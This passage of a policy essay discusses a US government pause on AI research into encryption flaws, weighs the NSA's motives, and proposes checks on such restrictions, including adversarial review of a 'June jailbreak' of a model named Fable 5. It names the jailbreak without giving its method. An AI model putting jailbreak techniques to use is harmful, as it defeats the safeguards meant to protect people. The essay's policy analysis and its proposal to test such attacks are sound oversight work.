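Official statements haven't helped much. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate, widespread threat, while a notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, found that the standards agency had named no affected algorithm either,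 and understands that the experts who know are sworn to secrecy. Others have had to guess. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, inferred from the NSA's choice of algorithms to flag that somebody may have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of code, without a quantum computer.

Whether companies were treated equally is the one check on motive that gives a fairly clear answer. The request reportedly went to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, the only one of the three that the administration has fought all year. That counts against a campaign to punish one company, but it doesn't show whether a code-breaking agency wants the new weaknesses for its own spying.

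The NSA's history makes this suspicion reasonable. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held the keys. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptography, including by influencing a federal standard for generating keys. This record is a good reason not to take the agency's word, but not a reason to think the weaknesses are imaginary.

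The strongest evidence against the spying motive is the NSA's warning. An agency that wanted to read messages through these weaknesses would hurt its own spying by urging people to abandon the affected codes, and VandeHei says the NSA issued the warning sooner than the companies expected. It may have had little choice, though, since at least three companies knew about the problem and somebody would eventually have talked. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

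Whether a pause is proportionate depends on what other countries can do. If no other country is close, a pause stops American companies from producing attacks that China might steal. VandeHei says such theft is one of the fears among intelligence officials. If Chinese researchers are only months behind, a pause mainly delays the people who would warn the public. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Castro, whose think tank receives money from technology companies, argues that restrictions would leave Americans more exposed.

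Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. This looks like a statement against interest because OpenAI's own research had stopped, but the company also needs the government's goodwill. The joint statement is more revealing because the companies were cooperating with the government and still endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

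No one has said when the pause would end. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027. If the purpose is to protect people until they switch, the restrictions should loosen as important systems switch. Some might remain, because the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data they could read later. But a pause that stayed just as strict after the switch would need another explanation.

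VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the NSA's caution, and it may well be wise, but outsiders could not find out whether the administration has applied one standard to Anthropic and another to its friends.

### Institutions that would make the checks possible

The most direct remedy is a statute that defines when the government may restrict a model and requires officials to give reasons. Congress could let officials act at once in an emergency but require a written explanation within days. The order would lapse unless they justified an extension to a judge. Similarly, a temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. A 14-day limit would have forced Commerce to defend the June order by 26 June.

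This would take time, and officials might have to lift a sound order because they hadn't finished their tests. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, so the hearing might add little. A permanent power to block releases could also become the barrier to entry that critics of licensing fear, unless the statute limited officials to published safety criteria.

A duty to publish would help people judge both the danger and the motive. The government could release a dated summary of each evaluation, listing the abilities tested, the comparison models and the result, while keeping the attack methods secret. Where even a summary would be dangerous, officials could publish a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. When they later released the document, anyone could confirm that it had existed when the fingerprint was published. A fingerprint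 from early June would have shown whether Commerce's evaluation came before its order.

Publication is risky because even careful hints help attackers. Valsorda made his guess from just the list of algorithms in the NSA's advice. The government already has a procedure for weighing such risks when it discovers software flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. A statute could extend it to discoveries that companies report and add members from outside the intelligence agencies.

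Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make advisers and testers more credible, but would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. A rule that let these people serve, but required them to publish their financial interests and stay out of decisions about a recent employer, would exclude less expertise. It would have to apply equally to a tester who came from Anthropic and an adviser with hundreds of technology investments.

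Evaluators mainly need funding that no company can withdraw. Congress created a model for this in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, when it set up a board to oversee auditors and funded it with compulsory fees on public companies. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million from a developer with $10 billion in revenue, as much as CAISI gets in a year, while startups with little revenue would pay little. But whoever distributed the money would gain power over the evaluators, and developers could still refuse evaluators access unless the law required it.

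Adversarial review is the best remedy when everyone in a dispute has a stake, because it doesn't require the sides to trust each other's motives. People who disagree about a danger design a test together and write down beforehand which results would change their minds. For the June jailbreak, Anthropic and the NSA could have chosen 50 hacking tasks that weaker models fail, agreed that success on more than a few would justify keeping Fable 5 offline, and then run Amazon's technique on each task many times.

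Such a review takes skilled people away from other work, and a side that expects to lose can delay it by arguing over its design. The review can still be done in secret if both teams have clearances. Since 2015, the federal court that approves intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint cleared outsiders to argue against the government. A similar panel could ask the NSA why research should stop and what would let it resume. The public would have to trust the panel's members, and the government could weaken the panel by choosing people unlikely to challenge it, so the law would need to give someone else the power to appoint them.
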